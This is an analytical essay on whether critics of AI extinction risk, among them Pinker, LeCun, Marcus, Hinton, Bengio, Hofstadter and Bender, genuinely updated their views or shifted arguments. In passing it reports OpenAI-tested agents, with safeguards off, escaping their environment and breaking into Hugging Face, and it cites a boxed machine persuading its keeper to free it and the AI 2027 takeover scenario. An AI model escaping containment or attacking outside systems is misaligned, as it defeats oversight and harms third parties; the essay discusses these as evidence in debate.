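A critic might multiply probabilities for the first four steps of the argument for AI risk and get a low result. "Hostile" here means only that the machine's aims conflict with human interests.

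| Step | First estimate | After progress in AI | What it would take to keep the old total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such machines are possible | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| They arrive soon | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| They are hostile to human interests | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| People cannot stop them | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| All four | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

Progress raises the first two numbers and leaves the other two alone, so the risk goes from one in 500 to one in 20, a 25-fold increase. The critic still thinks there is a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe and can honestly keep saying that AI probably won't wipe us out. To tell whether the critic has updated, we need to know whether they have noticed the increase, because their conclusion would be the same either way.

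A critic who keeps the old figure has to lower the last two probabilities from a combined 0.1 to 0.004. The last column shows one way to do this. Justifying the drop requires new evidence about hostility or control. Models that learn from human writing follow ordinary instructions far better than the machine in the paper-clip story, which is a reason to lower the third probability. The Hugging Face break-in is a reason to raise both, because OpenAI neither intended the attack nor traced it in time to stop it.

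Complaints about motives, distraction and regulatory capture supply no such evidence, since they concern the speakers or the response. They don't change any number in the table, with one small exception. Learning about the motives of company heads could justify lowering an estimate that a critic had raised on their word, but not one raised after seeing what the systems do.

A critic who only ever objected to the proposed response to AI risk has nothing to revise when estimates of the risk rise. Someone who said in 2015 that any licensing body would end up serving the largest firms, whatever the danger, can say it again today. But a critic who said that a law costs too much for so small a risk may have to reconsider. If the estimated probability of catastrophe rises from 0.2% to 5%, a law that cuts the risk by a tenth lowers that probability by 0.5 percentage points instead of 0.02, so a cost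 that was too high before may be reasonable now.

Sceptics have multiplied steps like this before. Yampolskiy quotes Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, who said that doomsday scenarios involve "a long sequence of if-then contingencies", any of which could fail and so prevent the disaster. In *AI Risk Skepticism – A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), Yampolskiy and Vemir Ambartsoumean, an independent researcher, call this argument incorrect because AI already does harm and grows more dangerous as it grows more sophisticated. Their reply doesn't answer Shermer, because present harm is not extinction and a long sequence of steps is less likely than its least likely step.

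A better reply is that a failed step blocks only the route to disaster that runs through it, and other routes may exist. Splitting an outcome into enough steps can also make almost anything look unlikely, since ten steps at 0.9 each multiply to only 0.35. The steps may also be connected. If machines arrive sooner, people have less time to learn to control them, so the fourth probability might rise along with the second. Raising the fourth from 0.2 to 0.4 would bring the critic's new total to 0.10.

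### How experts excuse failed forecasts

In his 2007 talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began studying political experts in the 1980s, recalled how advisers reacted when Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and the Soviet Union later collapsed. Liberal advisers had been sure that Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot, and conservative ones that the Soviet Union was permanent. Both groups found ways to explain away their mistakes. Tetlock called this an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", meaning that the advisers would have learned nothing no matter what happened.

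He went on to collect tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Experts whose forecasts had failed seldom simply said they had been wrong. They said the event was still coming and only the timing was off, that it had very nearly happened, or that an outside shock had disrupted events. Some said the conditions for the forecast had never existed, and others said politics is too unpredictable for a single failure to mean much. Any of these explanations can be true, but experts used them mainly after failures, even though a forecast that comes true can owe just as much to luck.

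Jason Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes two more findings from the book. Few experts allowed for the chance that their whole view was mistaken. For example, the critic with the fifty-year forecast should have given the day-long software jobs a probability of 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 9.5%. If she reported only the 5% that her own view implied, her estimate was too low by nearly half. Many experts also claimed afterwards to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they had, which makes it hard for them to learn from their mistakes.

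For the argument about AI, this means that a critic's own account of what he used to think is poor evidence, even if he is quite sincere, and the same goes for warners. The dated article or interview is better. (Tetlock has since taken up this subject himself, and Tetlock's CV of October 2025 lists a paper on belief updating in debates about AI risk.)

### Four signs

The easiest sign to check is whether the critic openly retracts the failed claim. Saying "I said this was impossible, and I was wrong" hurts the speaker's reputation somewhat, so people rarely say it without meaning it. Silence is harder to interpret, because most people never publish corrections and editors rarely ask for them. A critic may also retract a claim without admitting it, as when someone who wrote "never" later recalls writing "not easily".

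A change in a critic's confidence in the conclusion comes closest to what the definitions require, but most critics never gave that confidence as a number. Readers have to judge it from the critics' wording or from what they support. A critic who opposed all work on AI risk in 2015 and now wants companies to report dangerous incidents has probably raised her estimate of some risk from AI, even if she still calls extinction far-fetched.

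Dates help too. If a critic was already complaining about regulatory capture while the argument from impossibility still looked strong, the complaint can't be a replacement for that argument. The date that counts is when that critic first made the objection. The distraction objection was in print by 2016, but that doesn't count in favour of a critic who first raised it in 2023 after years of saying that the machines were centuries away. Raising an objection late doesn't prove bad faith, though, because people who expect no dangerous machines for two hundred years have little reason to discuss who would write the rules for them. Lawyers also make fallback arguments, claiming that the client was not there and that, if he was, he acted in self-defence, but they usually make both claims at the start of the trial.

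The sign of updating that is hardest to fake is an advance statement of what would change the person's mind. In 2020 Oren Etzioni proposed "canaries", developments that would warn of human-level AI. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy object that waiting for the canaries to collapse is like buying a fire extinguisher once the house is burning. That is a fair complaint about when to start work, but publishing a list of canaries also commits a critic to a test before anyone knows the result. The critic should also state how far their confidence would move if each development occurred. If one occurs and the critic merely names another, they are moving the target rather than updating.

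### Repairs made after the event

A rule that people must give up a theory whenever a prediction fails would be too strict, and scientists don't follow it. Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher of science who taught in London, tried to work out when they are entitled not to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he thought of a body of research as having a "hard core" of central claims and a "protective belt" of further assumptions that connect the core to things people can observe. Predictions come from both together:

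1. If the core and the belt are both true, astronomers will observe *O*.
2. They do not observe *O*.
3. So something in the core or the belt is false.

When a prediction fails, logic doesn't determine whether the fault lies in a theory's core or in its belt of auxiliary assumptions. If a planet strays from the path that Newton's laws predict, an astronomer can blame the laws or suppose that an unseen body is pulling on it. Lakatos thought it right to protect the core and adjust the belt, provided that the adjusted theory predicted new and surprising facts and some of those predictions came true. He called research that meets this condition progressive. One of his examples was Edmond Halley's use of Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return seventy-two years later.

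Lakatos called research degenerating when the repairs to its theory predict nothing new or when their predictions keep failing. His example was Marxism, which had predicted that the working class would grow poorer and that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrial country. When wages rose, Marxists explained it with a theory of imperialism. They also explained the revolution in industrially backward Russia and the uprisings in Berlin, Budapest and Prague. Lakatos complained that they had "cooked up" all these explanations after the event.

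Some critics' revised arguments do well on this test. Narayanan and Kapoor moved the argument from what AI can do to how slowly people adopt it. Their new claim would be proven false if hospitals and law firms handed over most of their work to AI within a few years of a breakthrough. A critic does badly if, each time a system passes a test of intelligence, he replies that the test never measured real intelligence and declines to name one that would.

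People who warn about AI risk can fail the test too. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy consider the objection that machines won't acquire drives such as self-preservation. They answer that if one account of how such drives arise is wrong, another may be right, so the danger can remain. They count rapid progress as a reason to prepare, and they also call the mistakes AI makes today "more evidence" of how unpredictable it will be. If success and failure both support the warning, neither is evidence for it. Tetlock observed something very similar in the political advisers.

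Lakatos's test needs care here, because he did not think it foolish to keep a theory while it was doing badly, and he insisted that degenerating research can recover. The test also suits people who have a theory better than people who only doubt one. A critic who says only that the case for AI risk is unproven doesn't have to make a novel prediction, just as an unpersuaded juror doesn't have to name another suspect.

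### Sorting objections by their mistakes

Most published lists of sceptics' arguments were written by people who warn about AI risk. In 2021 Yampolskiy grouped the objections mainly by subject, in six classes: priorities, technical matters, AI safety research, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. Two years later he and Ambartsoumean grouped them "by the type of mistaken thinking involved". Their headings include "Crux of Time Illusion", "'Something' Is Impossible Illusion" and "Negative Anthropocentricism", which is their name for the belief that only humans can ever have certain abilities.

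Anyone who classifies an objection as an "illusion" has already decided that it is wrong, so the classification can't be evidence that it is. Sorting objections by type of mistake leaves no category for a sound objection, or for one that was sound in 2015 and isn't now. It also can't help to separate updating from a moving target, because under it a critic who abandons a bad argument for a better one only moves from one kind of mistake to another.

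Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply to each objection in their survey, so its value depends on how good the replies are. Some are good, such as the point that safety research may take longer than the time available. PauseAI, a campaign group, summarises the survey in *Rebutting Skeptical Arguments About AI Existential Risks* and concludes that the sceptics "generally exhibit flawed reasoning". But none of the summary's six headings covers hype, distraction or regulatory capture. The closest, that regulation will prevent the risks, is almost the opposite of the complaint about capture. A reader who relied on this page would see the older objections answered and might not know that critics had others.

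The survey also compares doubts about AI risk with scepticism about other sciences. In the 2021 paper, Yampolskiy made this comparison explicit by defining "AI risk denial" as doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus, on the model of climate change denial. Climate scientists reached their consensus by measuring a warming that had already begun. Yampolskiy cites a broad consensus in the "AI Safety community, and beyond it", but people tend to join the AI safety field because they already think the risk is serious. Later in the paper, he answers the objection that most AI researchers are not worried by saying that reality isn't decided by vote, which is inconsistent with his appeal to consensus. He does concede that "skepticism" is the fairer word for doubts about future systems, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test those systems yet.

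Stuart Russell sorts the objections into three kinds. Some deny that there is a problem, some deflect it by saying that it is insoluble or that other things matter more, and some offer an instant solution, such as switching the machine off. "Deflection" is a loaded word, but the division is useful because critics don't have to abandon an objection of the second kind when AI improves. A more neutral method is to ask which step of the warners' argument an objection denies. We can do that before deciding who is right, and it shows which evidence would count.

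### Four explanations of the shift

Lakatos also advised historians to first try to explain a change of opinion as a reasonable response to the problem people thought they were facing, and to turn to psychology or politics only for whatever that doesn't explain. By that rule, bad faith should be the last explanation considered, but people usually start with it.

There is good reason to suspect that critics moved the target. Objections about what AI could do faded as AI began to do those things, but the practical conclusion, that people should not organise policy around extinction, stayed the same. Better test scores would not refute the newer objections, so they are much the kind someone would choose to protect that conclusion from further progress in AI.

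A reasonable person should give up a refuted argument, and the arguments that survive will be the ones that progress in AI doesn't affect. Some critics also changed their conclusion, as Eric Schmidt did. This can mislead anyone who studies the critics as a group, because those who update the most stop being critics. The remaining critics will look stubborn even if many of their former allies responded well to the evidence.

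The mix of arguments may also have changed because new critics joined, while hardly anyone changed their own argument. Suppose there were 100 critics in 2015, and 80 of them said advanced AI was impossible or far off. By 2023 another 400 have joined, of whom 40 say the same and 360 talk about money, power and present harms. The share who say advanced AI is impossible or far off has fallen from 80% to 24% (120 out of 500), even though nobody has changed their mind.

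The last explanation is that the newer objections respond to a different question, because the people warning about AI had begun to demand more. A critic who wanted to refuse a request for research had to argue that there was nothing to research. Once the proposal was to license or pause AI, a critic could reasonably ask who would hold the licences and what legislators would neglect in the meantime, even while thinking the danger was real. On this view, neither set of objections could replace the other.

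These explanations lead to different expectations about what critics wrote and what they will write next.

| If critics… | One person's writings over the years should show | Later on |
|---|---|---|
| moved the target | An old reason vanishes without comment, a new one follows, and the conclusion is as firm as ever | A third reason appears if the second fails |
| updated | A higher estimate of the danger or a narrower objection, sometimes with an admission | Further changes as evidence comes in, including downward ones if AI stalls |
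| are different people | Veterans repeat what they always said, and newcomers never discussed whether the machines were possible | The mix changes when new groups join the debate |
| answer a different question | A steady opinion about the danger, alongside new objections to new proposals | The newer objections come and go with bills and open letters, whatever the test scores do |

More than one of these four explanations can be true, even of the same critic, who may have updated on dates while moving the target on control. Counting how often each objection appears in the press will not separate them. Better systems, new critics and bolder demands from people warning about AI risk all arrived between November 2022 and May 2023, so all four explanations predict that the mix of objections would change in those months. They make different predictions about what a particular person wrote before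 and after that winter.

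## What individual critics said before and after

In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, a group of academics argued by email about whether language models would keep improving as companies made them larger. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was then about to take leave to work on safety at OpenAI, recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* that he and Scott Alexander were more impressed by GPT-3's abilities, while Steven Pinker, Gary Marcus, Ernest Davis and Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, were more impressed by its blunders. About a year later, Hofstadter was saying in public that machines might soon eclipse humanity, while Pinker and Marcus still thought such talk overblown. They had all watched the same systems improve, so they probably reacted differently because their earlier doubts had different grounds.

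### Steven Pinker before ChatGPT and just after

In November 2014, in comments for the website Edge, Pinker complained that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Intelligence, he argued, is the ability to find means to a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. Humans often want power because natural selection shaped them that way, but a machine with a different history would want it only if somebody gave it that goal. This denies step three of the warners' argument, that machines might pursue ends nobody wanted. The objection applies equally to weak and strong machines, and Pinker never relied mainly on the claim that smart machines were impossible.

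Steven Pinker added two more arguments in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He argued that stories of AI catastrophe contradict themselves, because they assume people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and a machine that can rewire brains but can't understand what its makers meant by "make paper clips". He also wrote that, once we set the fantasies aside, AI is like any other technology, which people develop gradually, test before they use, and keep adjusting to make safer.

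People who warn about AI risk have an answer to the first argument, at least to the part about the machine. A system could understand what its makers meant and still do something else because training had rewarded something else. The agents that broke into Hugging Face are a small example. The argument about engineering is of a different kind because it is partly a forecast of how AI companies would behave.

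Pinker also doubted how far language models would go. Alexander lists three occasions, starting in 2019, around the time of GPT-2. The second was Pinker's 2022 guess about the sum with the trophies. In 2023 Pinker noted that chatbots couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and in the evening had been alive in the afternoon, and added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." On METR's measure he was wrong, since the length of job that models can finish has doubled every few months. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which Alexander prefers, progress looks more like a straight line, so a defender could dispute the word "exponentially". But models soon got much better, contrary to what all three remarks suggested.

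In *Steven Pinker on ChatGPT and AGI (Feb 2023)*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter thought Pinker's idea of what AI could do was "pretty rapidly becoming out-of-date". The commenter, who studies Indonesian and Spanish, had just had a conversation with a chatbot that switched between the two languages.

Pinker's harshest passage about people who warn of AI risk comes from a March 2023 email exchange that Hanania published in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* reproduces the passage. Pinker wrote that people who worry about extinction start from a couple of assumptions, add one dubious step after another, and end up far beyond anything experience supports. Their deduction, he wrote, "exponentiates our ignorance with each link in the chain of hypotheticals". He called this an occupational hazard of belonging to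 a community that prides itself on raw brainpower. Michael Shermer makes the same argument against long sequences of ifs, but Pinker also offers a diagnosis of the people who rely on them.

### Pinker and Alexander in the autumn of 2026

On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate, saying that Pinker had done enough calling people like him paranoid and preposterous. Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He called formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", because they reduce a complex question to a yes or no and reward the best put-down. He praised Alexander's integrity and apologised for any unintended offence, but he still calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", including the one in which a paper-clip machine uses human bodies as raw material.

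According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese summary of a report in The Decoder, Pinker made two admissions in the same letter. He said he had underestimated how capable large language models would become, and that he had not expected AI companies to release their products so recklessly. He found it ironic that many of the people driving the race came from the community that had been warning about it. The dangers he takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints. He recommends careful safety engineering, backed by independent oversight, clear responsibility and human control. Because this account is a summary of a summary, it can't show how strongly he put any of this, but the admissions are specific, and few critics have made any.

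The admission about the companies is the more damaging to his older case. In 2018 he argued that the ordinary habits of engineers were a reason not to worry. If the companies are reckless, that reason is weaker, and so is half of his argument about contradiction, which relied on people not being foolish enough to deploy a powerful machine carelessly. OpenAI did test the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but with safeguards off and in an environment they could get out of.

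Part of the quarrel is about manners. Alexander had written on X that Pinker's main contributions were making or spreading claims that people who warn about AI are only afraid because they are male, that their unconventional lives make them untrustworthy, and that people should laugh them out of the room. Pinker replied that he had never called Alexander names, or even publicly disagreed with him, and that "attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person". Both have a point. Pinker's 2014 remark about alpha males was aimed at an assumption in the stories, though readers could easily apply it to the storytellers. His 2023 passage went further by attributing a belief to the vanity of the group that holds it.

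Alexander answered with an open letter of his own. He thought Pinker's public writing on AI had been dishonourable, and he admitted that he had proposed the debate so he could read Pinker's words back to him on a stage and ask "Really? Really?" after each sentence, rather than to find the truth. His main reply to the arguments in Pinker's letter was that at each generation of AI, Pinker had found it implausible that the next would be much better, and that each time it was. He argued that the default assumption should now be that this continues.

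This is fair as a record of forecasts, and Alexander wrote down his own forecast in 2022, before anyone knew the answer. The record bears on steps one and two, which concern what machines will be able to do and when. It doesn't affect Pinker's 2014 argument. A model can go from failing questions about trophies to proving theorems without acquiring a wish to rule anybody, so a critic who never relied on machines staying weak doesn't have to give up his conclusion. Answering Pinker's argument requires evidence about what capable systems try to do.

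On 23 November Pinker (2026) replied at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, taking his first heading, "Really? Really?", from Alexander. He opens with the ending of *AI 2027*, the scenario Alexander helped write, in which a superintelligent system releases a dozen biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. He notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three, which is higher than the odds bettors were giving Marco Rubio of becoming the Republican candidate in 2028. He also points out that 2027, the year the scenario's writers thought most likely when they published it, was about six weeks away.

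That last jab is a little unfair. In the passage Pinker quotes, the killing happens in mid-2030. The scenario has AI taking over AI research in 2027, and Pinker himself mentions that the writers' median dates were later than their most likely one. But his choice of passage is reasonable, because it is the kind of story critics find hardest to believe, and Alexander put his name to it.

The passage also shows how little disagreement remains. Pinker worries about bioterrorism and unconstrained agents, which together make up most of the ending of *AI 2027*, with its agent that nobody controls and its weapon that can kill millions. He does not accept that a machine that had been running the world quite successfully would decide that people were in the way. After twelve years and two admissions about other matters, the dispute is again about the machine's motive, the point he raised first.

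The evidence that he updated his views, rather than just replacing failed arguments with new ones, is mixed but stronger than Alexander allows. He reportedly admitted that his claim about scaling had failed. His main argument dates from 2014, so he can't have invented it to replace that claim. His published list of dangers now includes agents, so his view of what is dangerous may have widened. His conclusion that extinction scenarios are preposterous has not visibly changed.

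By Pinker's own argument, his estimate of the risk should have risen a little. If ignorance compounds with each doubtful link, then making any link more certain makes the whole chain less doubtful, and better models and careless companies have made two links more certain. The total could still be small enough for someone to honestly call it preposterous. But Pinker gives no number and rejects other people's, calling them "moods with decimal points", a phrase quoted by Robbins (2026) in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a parody in which the novelist marks both men's essays. Without even a rough figure, nobody can tell whether Pinker took the increase into account.

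Alexander and Pinker agree less than the parody's Ayn Rand claims. She tells them that they agree on nearly everything, since both think AI is dangerous, both want regulation and neither wants a ban. But Alexander wants an international agreement to slow AI down, while Pinker wants good engineering under outside supervision, and the two policies could lead to very different speeds of AI development. Pinker was on Shermer's podcast on 27 November, and according to the episode notes, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), he was still asking whether intelligence brings a desire for power and where the odds of extinction come from.

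In his letter, Pinker wrote that bets should be about "verifiable predictions" and not about which speaker an audience prefers. A prediction from him, with a deadline, about what AI agents will not do when their safeguards fail would test his argument about motives better than another exchange of essays.

### Yann LeCun

LeCun has made much the same argument about motives for almost as long. In September 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published "Don't Fear the Terminator" in *Scientific American*. They argued that animals evolved a survival instinct, which gives rise to the urge to dominate, and that AI has neither because it never had to evolve. LeCun often mentions orangutans, which are nearly as clever as chimpanzees but live mostly alone and take little interest in dominating each other.

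Stuart Russell replied that autumn, in an online discussion, with the example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. LeCun answered that people would have to be extraordinarily stupid to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended goal without building in safeguards. Pinker made nearly the same point in 2018, and the events of 2026 count against both. Companies do give their agents open-ended goals, and OpenAI deliberately removed some of the safeguards for what seemed a good reason. None of those agents was superintelligent, and LeCun could say that people would take more care with one that was, but that is a hope, and the evidence for it is not encouraging.

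Yann LeCun's claims about language models have held up less well. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he said everyone knows that if you push a table, an object on it moves too. He argued that no text explains this, so a model trained only on text would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". Fourteen months later, GPT-4 could correctly say that the object moves. In March 2023, LeCun posted a puzzle about seven gears in a ring, each meshing with its neighbours, and asked which way one of them would turn. None can turn, because seven is an odd number. Users soon got GPT-4 to give the right answer with some prompting.

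LeCun has a decent defence. Once a famous scientist publishes a puzzle, thousands of people write about it, and the next model may be trained on what they wrote. Answering a question about a table in words is also easier than predicting what happens next in a video of one, which is the ability he thinks machines will need. Still, "never" was a strong word. He has kept the general claim and changed the examples, which is one sign of a moving target. He now says that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. That is harder to refute than his claim about the table, because no one can say in advance how to recognise a non-viable path while still on it.

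Yann LeCun's timeline for human-level AI is closer to that of people who warn about AI risk than his tone suggests. In October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take several years if not a decade, and pointed out that this wasn't far from Sam Altman's guess of several thousand days. So his lack of alarm doesn't depend on human-level AI being far away. He told the BBC in June 2023 that fears of AI taking over were "preposterously ridiculous" and argued, as he had in 2019, that people were projecting human nature onto machines. A few months later he added the charge of regulatory capture to this argument.

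LeCun's position on the danger itself hasn't changed, and I think it should have. When he discussed safeguards in 2019, he made a testable claim about human behaviour, and it has failed some of the tests.

### Gary Marcus

Marcus never shared Pinker and LeCun's conclusion, though he is often listed with them. In October 2013 he argued in *The New Yorker* that people should think about the threat of AI. He expected machines to overtake humans at nearly everything by the end of the century, perhaps sooner, and he wouldn't dismiss the chance that they would compete with people for resources. His disagreements with people who warn about AI risk have been about timing and language models.

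In 2022 he put his doubts in writing in ways that others could check. In the spring he offered Elon Musk a bet of $100,000 that by the end of 2029 AI would manage at most two of five tasks:

- watch a film and explain what is happening in it
- read a novel and answer questions about the plot and the characters
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
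- turn any mathematical proof written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

Musk didn't take it up. On Christmas Day, Marcus published predictions for GPT-4, which had not yet been released. He wrote that it would still make stupid errors nobody could foresee and state falsehoods fluently, that it would not be a general intelligence, and that the problem of getting machines to do what people want would remain unsolved.

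Most of that held up when GPT-4 arrived. Alexander was right about the trophies, and Marcus was right that the model would go on inventing things. Marcus's bet looks weaker now, because models have improved fastest at text, code and mathematics. Four of the five tasks look much nearer, and he would lose if AI managed three. The kitchen task is the safest for him. In December 2024 he made another bet, with the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, on ten harder tasks due by the end of 2027. Marcus has done more than any other well-known critic to say in advance what would prove him wrong, but his bets are about ability, and a win would tell us little about danger.

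Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, turned on the warners early in 2026. He had drafted the argument the summer before and wished he had posted it then. It goes like this:

1. Many warners said that human-level AI was about to arrive.
2. This gave the companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that language models were vital to the nation's survival.
3. The companies became very rich, and the government wanted the technology badly enough to bully the one firm that set conditions. When Dario Amodei refused to let the military use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance, or for drones with no human in the loop, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, took a deal with OpenAI instead.
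4. Armed forces are now using unreliable AI in war, where its mistakes could cost thousands or even millions of lives.

Marcus suggested that people who warned about AI in order to slow it down had instead sped it up. This is a version of the complaint about hype, but Marcus wanted the companies restrained, and he objected to what the warnings caused, not to why people gave them. His argument is weakest where it holds that the forecasts made the government want language models. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, and Washington had been worrying about China for years, so the government had plenty of other reasons to want them. Marcus wrote only that the hype was perhaps part of the cause, which is about as far as the evidence goes. He also claimed that the forecasts had always been widely off the mark, a strong claim when most of the predicted dates hadn't come yet.

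By September, Gary Marcus sounded different. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, many critics dismissed his warning as publicity. Marcus, quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, disagreed with Coxon about timing and thought he was exaggerating what AI would do soon, but found his account a "disconcerting (and plausible)" view of dangerous thinking inside two leading companies. Marcus also complained that insiders who predict extinction tend to know very little about the fields, such as biology, where they expect the disaster to begin.

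That is consistent with what Marcus already believed, though it sounds like a concession. He had signed the letter asking for a pause, and in May 2023 he testified alongside Altman at a Senate hearing and called for a safety review like the one for new medicines. He can think that the machines are overrated and the companies reckless, and be alarmed by both. He has less reason than Pinker to be surprised by the recklessness, since he had been predicting it. He seems to have changed his position very little, and he would say he had little reason to.

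### People who changed sides

Neil deGrasse Tyson used to answer worries about AI by saying that people could just unplug it. By the usual account, he changed his mind in the late 2010s after hearing a discussion on Sam Harris's podcast about a machine that is locked in a box and talks its keeper into letting it out. No real machine had done this, but the argument was new to him. Hinton later pointed out the same weakness in the off switch. The story is loosely documented because it rests on Tyson's remarks on stages and podcasts, and he published no essay on the subject before or after he changed his mind.

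Geoffrey Hinton's record is much better, and he changed his mind less than people say. In 2015 he told a *New Yorker* journalist that he didn't expect human-level AI before 2070. He also said that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones, and that he carried on with the research because "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". So he accepted step four long before he began warning about AI risk, and he stayed quiet because he denied step two.

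In 2023 he told the *New York Times* that he no longer thought such machines were 30 to 50 years away or more. That May he guessed 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. He gave two main reasons. First, large language models had about a trillion connections, compared with about a hundred trillion in the human brain, yet they stored far more facts than any person. This suggested that they learned more efficiently. Second, digital systems can share what they learn. Thousands of identical copies can each train on different data and then average the changes to their connections, so every copy gains what the others learned. People can share what they learn only by talking, which is much slower.

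The point about copies had always been true of digital computers, so part of the change was in his attention. The models' performance was new, and it made the old fact frightening. He plainly and publicly retracted the failed estimate and changed his conclusion accordingly, one of the clearest updates anyone in this debate has made. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports his estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, and his recent warning that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act.

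In a January 2016 interview with *MIT Technology Review*, Yoshua Bengio played down the idea that machines might eliminate people, although he had signed the 2015 letter asking for research on safety. Before ChatGPT, he thought human-level AI was probably 20 to 100 years away. In the summer of 2023, he gave a 90% chance that it would take 5 to 20 years.

Bengio later explained why he had been slow to take AI risk seriously. He had read Russell's *Human Compatible* and discussed it with his students, but it hadn't changed what he worked on. He wrote that it is hard for a researcher to accept that his life's work may do great harm, and that he had looked away partly because he wanted to feel good about what he did. He had no reason to invent this explanation, because it does him no credit. His account is evidence that a critic can hold a sincere opinion about when advanced AI will arrive for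 reasons that have little to do with timing. It doesn't show that other critics do the same, and people who warn about AI risk might be misled just as easily by a wish to feel important.

Hofstadter changed his mind in about a year. In June 2022 he published an article in *The Economist* with some of GPT-3's answers to absurd questions. Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, the model answered October 2016. He concluded that it had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. In an interview the next year, he said some of his deepest beliefs were collapsing. For decades he had assumed that machines as intelligent as people were too far away to worry about, and he had never imagined that a network that only passes signals forward, one layer to the next, could produce anything like thought. Now he feared that AI would soon be as incomprehensible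 to people as people are to cockroaches.

Hofstadter's fear differed somewhat from that of the people warning about AI risk. He was mourning the idea that human minds are deep and special, and he had felt some of that dread years earlier, when computers began to compose passable music. He also still thought the blunders mattered. In July 2023 he published an essay in *The Atlantic* complaining that GPT-4's imitation of his writing was flat and false. But he had come to think that a machine could write badly about *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and still be on its way to surpassing humans.

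Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter had all been calm about AI because they thought advanced systems were far off. When the systems improved, they lost that reason, had little else to support their view, and changed their minds. Pinker and LeCun had relied on the claim that machines won't want power, and better test scores don't bear on that claim. This difference explains why only the first group changed position, without assuming that either group is more honest. It also suggests asking critics who are calm about AI today what their reason would be if advanced AI arrived next year.

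### Emily Bender

In 2020 Emily Bender and the linguist Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text learns the form of language but cannot learn its meaning. In a 2021 paper she, Timnit Gebru and others called such systems "stochastic parrots" and listed the harms of building ever-larger ones: the energy they use, the prejudices they absorb, and the readers who mistake their output for a person's considered opinion. When the pause letter came out in March 2023, she posted a commentary calling it "dripping with AI hype".

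Better models could disprove very little of this. A model that writes more convincingly is more likely to mislead readers, so progress strengthens that part of her case. The claim about meaning is about what understanding is, and most people who dispute it are disputing the definition.

Bender and Koller did offer one example that later systems could prove wrong. A clever octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to impersonate one of the islanders purely from the patterns in the messages. The other islander is attacked by a bear, picks up some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. The octopus can't give useful advice because it has never seen a stick or a bear. Chatbots have never seen a bear either, but they now give quite sensible advice about one. Bender can reply that they are recombining advice that people wrote, and that recombining isn't understanding. This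 may well be right, but the advice would still be useful to the islander. The example turned out to be wrong about whether a text-trained system can act effectively in a situation it has only read about, and that question matters more for the AI risk claim than whether the system understands.

Her view in autumn 2026 is the same as before. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* quotes her lament about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She says journalists listen uncritically to people from the industry, whether they promise wonders or predict doom, and put critical voices in a "sceptics box". She made largely the same argument in 2021, so it would be unfair to accuse her of changing her reasons. A more reasonable complaint is that she uses one reason to dismiss both the claim that these systems understand and the claim that they can do a great deal, even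 though the evidence on the second has changed enormously.

### Eight famous people

| Critic | Earlier | Later | Admitted a failed claim? | Did the conclusion move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steven Pinker | 2014–2018: machines won't want power, and engineers will test them | November 2026: doom scenarios still preposterous, but agents and misuse are real dangers | Yes, according to reports, on models and on companies | Not on extinction |
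| Yann LeCun | 2019: no urge to dominate; 2022: text alone can't teach basic physics | 2026: language models are not the way to human-level AI | Not plainly | No |
| Gary Marcus | 2013: a threat to take seriously; 2022: larger models will go on blundering | September 2026: warners wrong on timing, companies dangerous | Says his forecasts were right | Hardly; he already wanted regulation |
| Neil deGrasse Tyson | Before about 2018: unplug it | Afterwards: unplugging may not work | Yes | Yes |
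| Geoffrey Hinton | 2015: not before 2070 | 2026: 10–20% chance of extinction | Yes | Yes, though he already doubted that people could keep control |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2016: fear of machines misplaced | Since 2023: within 5 to 20 years, and dangerous | Yes, with reasons for his slowness | Yes |
| Douglas Hofstadter | June 2022: GPT-3 is clueless | 2023: machines may soon eclipse people | Yes | Yes |
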